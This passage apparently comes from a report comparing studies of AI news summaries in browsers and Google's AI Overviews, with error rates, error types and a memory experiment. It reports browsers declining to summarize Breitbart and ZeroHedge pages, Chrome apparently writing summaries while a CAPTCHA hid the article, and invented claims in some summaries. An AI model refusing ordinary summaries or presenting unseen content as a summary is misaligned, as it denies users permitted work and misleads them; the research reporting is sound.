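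To answer a question about the news, an assistant has to find suitable articles and then summarize them. If someone asks who governs a country and the assistant finds an article from before the last election, its summary may be perfectly faithful to the article and still give the wrong name. If it finds the right article but confuses the winner with the loser, the error comes from the summarizing.

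The share of inaccurate answers combines the two kinds of failure. It helps users judge how far to trust an assistant, but it isn't an error rate for summaries and shouldn't be compared with the rates from the annotation studies.

### Summaries in web browsers

Xia and colleagues avoided the search step by testing the summary functions of web browsers, which summarize an article the user already has open. They tested Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot), and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity.

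The researchers drew 1,000 political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 from each of 15 US news outlets. Five outlets lean left (including CNN and The New York Times), five are centrist (including Reuters and the Associated Press), and five lean right (including Fox News and The Wall Street Journal). In February and March 2026, a program opened each article in each browser, requested the standard summary and saved the result. After removing failed attempts, very short articles and pages with only video or audio, the researchers had 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles.

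GPT-5.5 then rewrote each summary as a list of sentences that make sense alone and compared each sentence with the article. A sentence was supported if the article confirmed every fact in it, and contradicted if the article conflicted with at least one. It was unverifiable if it had a fact that the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. The first three columns of figures show averages per summary.

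| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the browsers are broadly accurate, and more so than the BBC studies had suggested. But the last column shows that nearly three out of four summaries contained at least one sentence that the article did not fully support, and many of the older annotation studies counted a summary as unfaithful if it had even one such sentence. Comet had the most summaries without errors even though Edge had the higher average, so Comet's errors must be concentrated in fewer summaries.

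Accuracy did not depend on an outlet's politics. Average accuracy ranged from 79.0% for Fox News to 87.0% for the libertarian magazine Reason, both of which count as right-leaning. The left-leaning Guardian was near the bottom, at 79.6%. Averages across 19 topics differed by no more than five percentage points.

### How serious the browsers' errors were

All these figures rely on GPT-5.5's labels, which the researchers compared with human labels for 880 sentences from 90 summaries. The labels matched for 94% of the sentences, but a model that labeled every sentence accurate would have matched for at least 81.5%, the share that people found accurate. Two people labeled 269 of the sentences separately and agreed on 87% of them (kappa 0.67). They settled their differences, and one of them labeled the remaining 611 sentences alone.

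Labeling mistakes probably did not distort the average much. Human annotators labeled 18.5% of the sentences in the sample inaccurate, close to the 17.2% that GPT-5.5 found in the whole collection.

An annotator also classified the 163 inaccurate sentences in the sample. The table combines the contradicted and the unverifiable ones.

| Type of error | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | 51 (31%) | Advocates and local officials expected about 200 immigration agents in Chicago, but only one advocate had given that number. |
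| Overstatement of something the article implies | 37 (23%) | Removed books seem to have been chosen by keywords "related to gender and diversity", but the article mentions only keywords. |
| Inaccurate wording | 27 (17%) | Donald Trump "has not attempted" to reconcile with Nikki Haley, but the article reports a few attempts. |
| Information from elsewhere on the page | 19 (12%) | The location of a fire comes from the title of an embedded video. |
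| Accurate background | 19 (12%) | The stock indexes Sensex and Nifty are Indian. |
| Invented claim | 9 (6%) | Trump withheld the date of planned raids "due to security concerns", but the article gives no reason. |
| Correction of the article's own mistake | 1 (1%) | The summary gives the right title of a book by Anthony Fauci. |

Whether true additions count as errors matters less here than for BART's XSum summaries, where about half of the additions were true. Accepting accurate background, information from elsewhere on the page and the one correction would remove 39 of the 163 errors and lower the share of inaccurate sentences from 18.5% to 14.1%. Most of the errors misstate what the article reports.

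Xia and colleagues consider most of the errors minor, since only about 1% of sentences contained an invented claim. However, the nine invented claims were in nine different summaries, so one summary in ten had one. Wrong attribution isn't always minor in news either, because a prediction from officials carries more weight than the same prediction from a single activist.

The rates also leave out some failures. Breitbart and ZeroHedge are missing from the study because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages. Chrome sometimes produced what looked like a normal summary while a CAPTCHA, a test to block automated visitors, was covering the page. The researchers discarded 628 such responses from Chrome, compared with seven each from Edge and Comet. Ordinary readers run into these tests less often than automated programs do, but the responses suggest that Chrome may write a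 summary even when it can't access the article.

A sentence-by-sentence check also can't detect a change of emphasis. The summaries were usually calmer than the articles, and 56% of the articles that expressed anger had less angry summaries. A summary can also be more alarming than its article, even when every sentence is accurate. One article opened with the news that a fire was under control, but its summaries opened with the outbreak.

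### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results and summarize several web pages, with links to them. Google has reported that the feature has more than 2 billion users. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) took 55,393 popular searches from Google's public list of trends and entered them between March 13 and April 21, 2026. About half concerned sports. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 64.7% of those that began with a question word such as "how" or "is".

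Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages. The model checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | The same information |
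| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. | The date and starting time, and the usual length of the show |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024. | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit. |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

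The last three labels together account for 11.0% of claims. Low-quality sources were not the main reason. The cited sites were more credible on average than the other first-page results, and source credibility had almost no correlation with the share of supported claims (about 0.05).

The true rate may be considerably lower, because the researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the links Google cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is generous, since many of these claims conflicted with a page the researchers did read. Some pages had also changed by the time the program saved them. In the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims had support, mainly because the forecasts had changed.

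Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two cases, the verdict was too favorable. The reviewers read the same saved pages as Grok, so they could not find support on pages that the program had missed.

Errors were less common on some important subjects. For health, 94.8% of claims were supported, and for politics 93.7%, though the political sample had only 162 overviews. Readers can find an error only if they open the cited pages, and the overviews make that less likely. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

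### True answers without support

In another test of AI Overviews, The New York Times and the AI company Oumi used a standard set of factual questions with known answers. They checked separately whether the overviews were true and whether their sources supported them. The overviews were right 91% of the time in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*.

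Support for the answers got worse over the same period, even as accuracy improved. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages did not fully back 37% of the correct answers when Google used Gemini 2 and 56% after it switched to Gemini 3. Google objected that the question set, which OpenAI developed, contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. That objection applies mainly to the 91% accuracy figure, since a wrong answer key would not affect whether a linked page supports a statement.

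### Why the rates differ

Oumi's 56% is a share of whole answers, while the 11% that Xu and colleagues found is a share of claims. Xu and colleagues also found that 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's figure, although the two studies used different questions and Oumi's figure covers only correct answers.

| Study | What the checker compared | Unsupported statements | Texts with at least one |
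|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Browser summary and article | 17.2% of sentences | 73.5% of summaries |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overview and all cited pages | 11.0% of claims | 58% of overviews |
| Oumi | Correct AI Overview and linked pages | not reported | 56% of correct answers |

Even the two rates for statements use different units. A sentence often contains several facts, and Xia and colleagues counted a sentence as inaccurate if any of its facts lacked support. If each sentence contained two facts, and each fact independently had a 9% chance of being unsupported, 17.2% of the sentences (1 − 0.91²) would be inaccurate. The browsers' rate per claim could therefore be lower than the AI Overviews' rate.

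The tasks also differ. A browser summarizes one article, and only that article can support the summary. An AI Overview cites about eight pages, any of which can support a claim, but Google first has to choose them. The assistants in the BBC studies also had to search, and a reader can mark their answers down for outdated sources or missing credit, which checking a single summary against its article does not cover.

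The dates of these studies matter because the products keep changing. The BBC studies came out in 2025, and Xia and colleagues collected their summaries a year after the first one. The browsers may have done better because their models were newer, their task was easier, or both.

The raters also differed. People judged the assistants' answers, GPT-5.5 judged the browsers' summaries, and Grok judged the overviews. Each followed different instructions about what counts as an error. Vectara's leaderboard differs in all of these respects, so its 13.6% rate for Gemini 3 Pro can't be compared with the rates for Gemini in Chrome.

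### Effects on memory

Neither the browser study nor the AI Overviews study examined how errors affect readers. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested one possible harm in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, though with summaries of video instead of news articles. They first had AI systems summarize two nearly identical 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who then gets up. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision.

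About 330 people then took part in a memory experiment. They watched the accident, read either an accurate or a misleading AI summary of it one to two days later, and then took a test on what they had seen, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026). Those who had read an accurate summary were right about 84% of the time, compared with 45% for those who had read a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

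Telling participants that an AI had written the summary made no difference, and neither did their familiarity with AI or their trust in it. This is a reason to doubt that warnings like Apple's are enough, although Apple's also mentions possible mistakes.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about news. Its participants had seen the event themselves, so the summary could conflict with what they remembered. Most people who read a news summary have no such memory and may believe its errors. The closest parallel in news is someone who reads an article or watches a report and later sees a summary of it.

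The results are more directly relevant to people who check summaries of events they witnessed. Police officers in several American states already file reports that software drafted from their body camera audio, according to SmarterArticles. Sim, Eiger and Kohno warn that people who are supposed to correct an AI's mistakes may instead come to remember them as facts.
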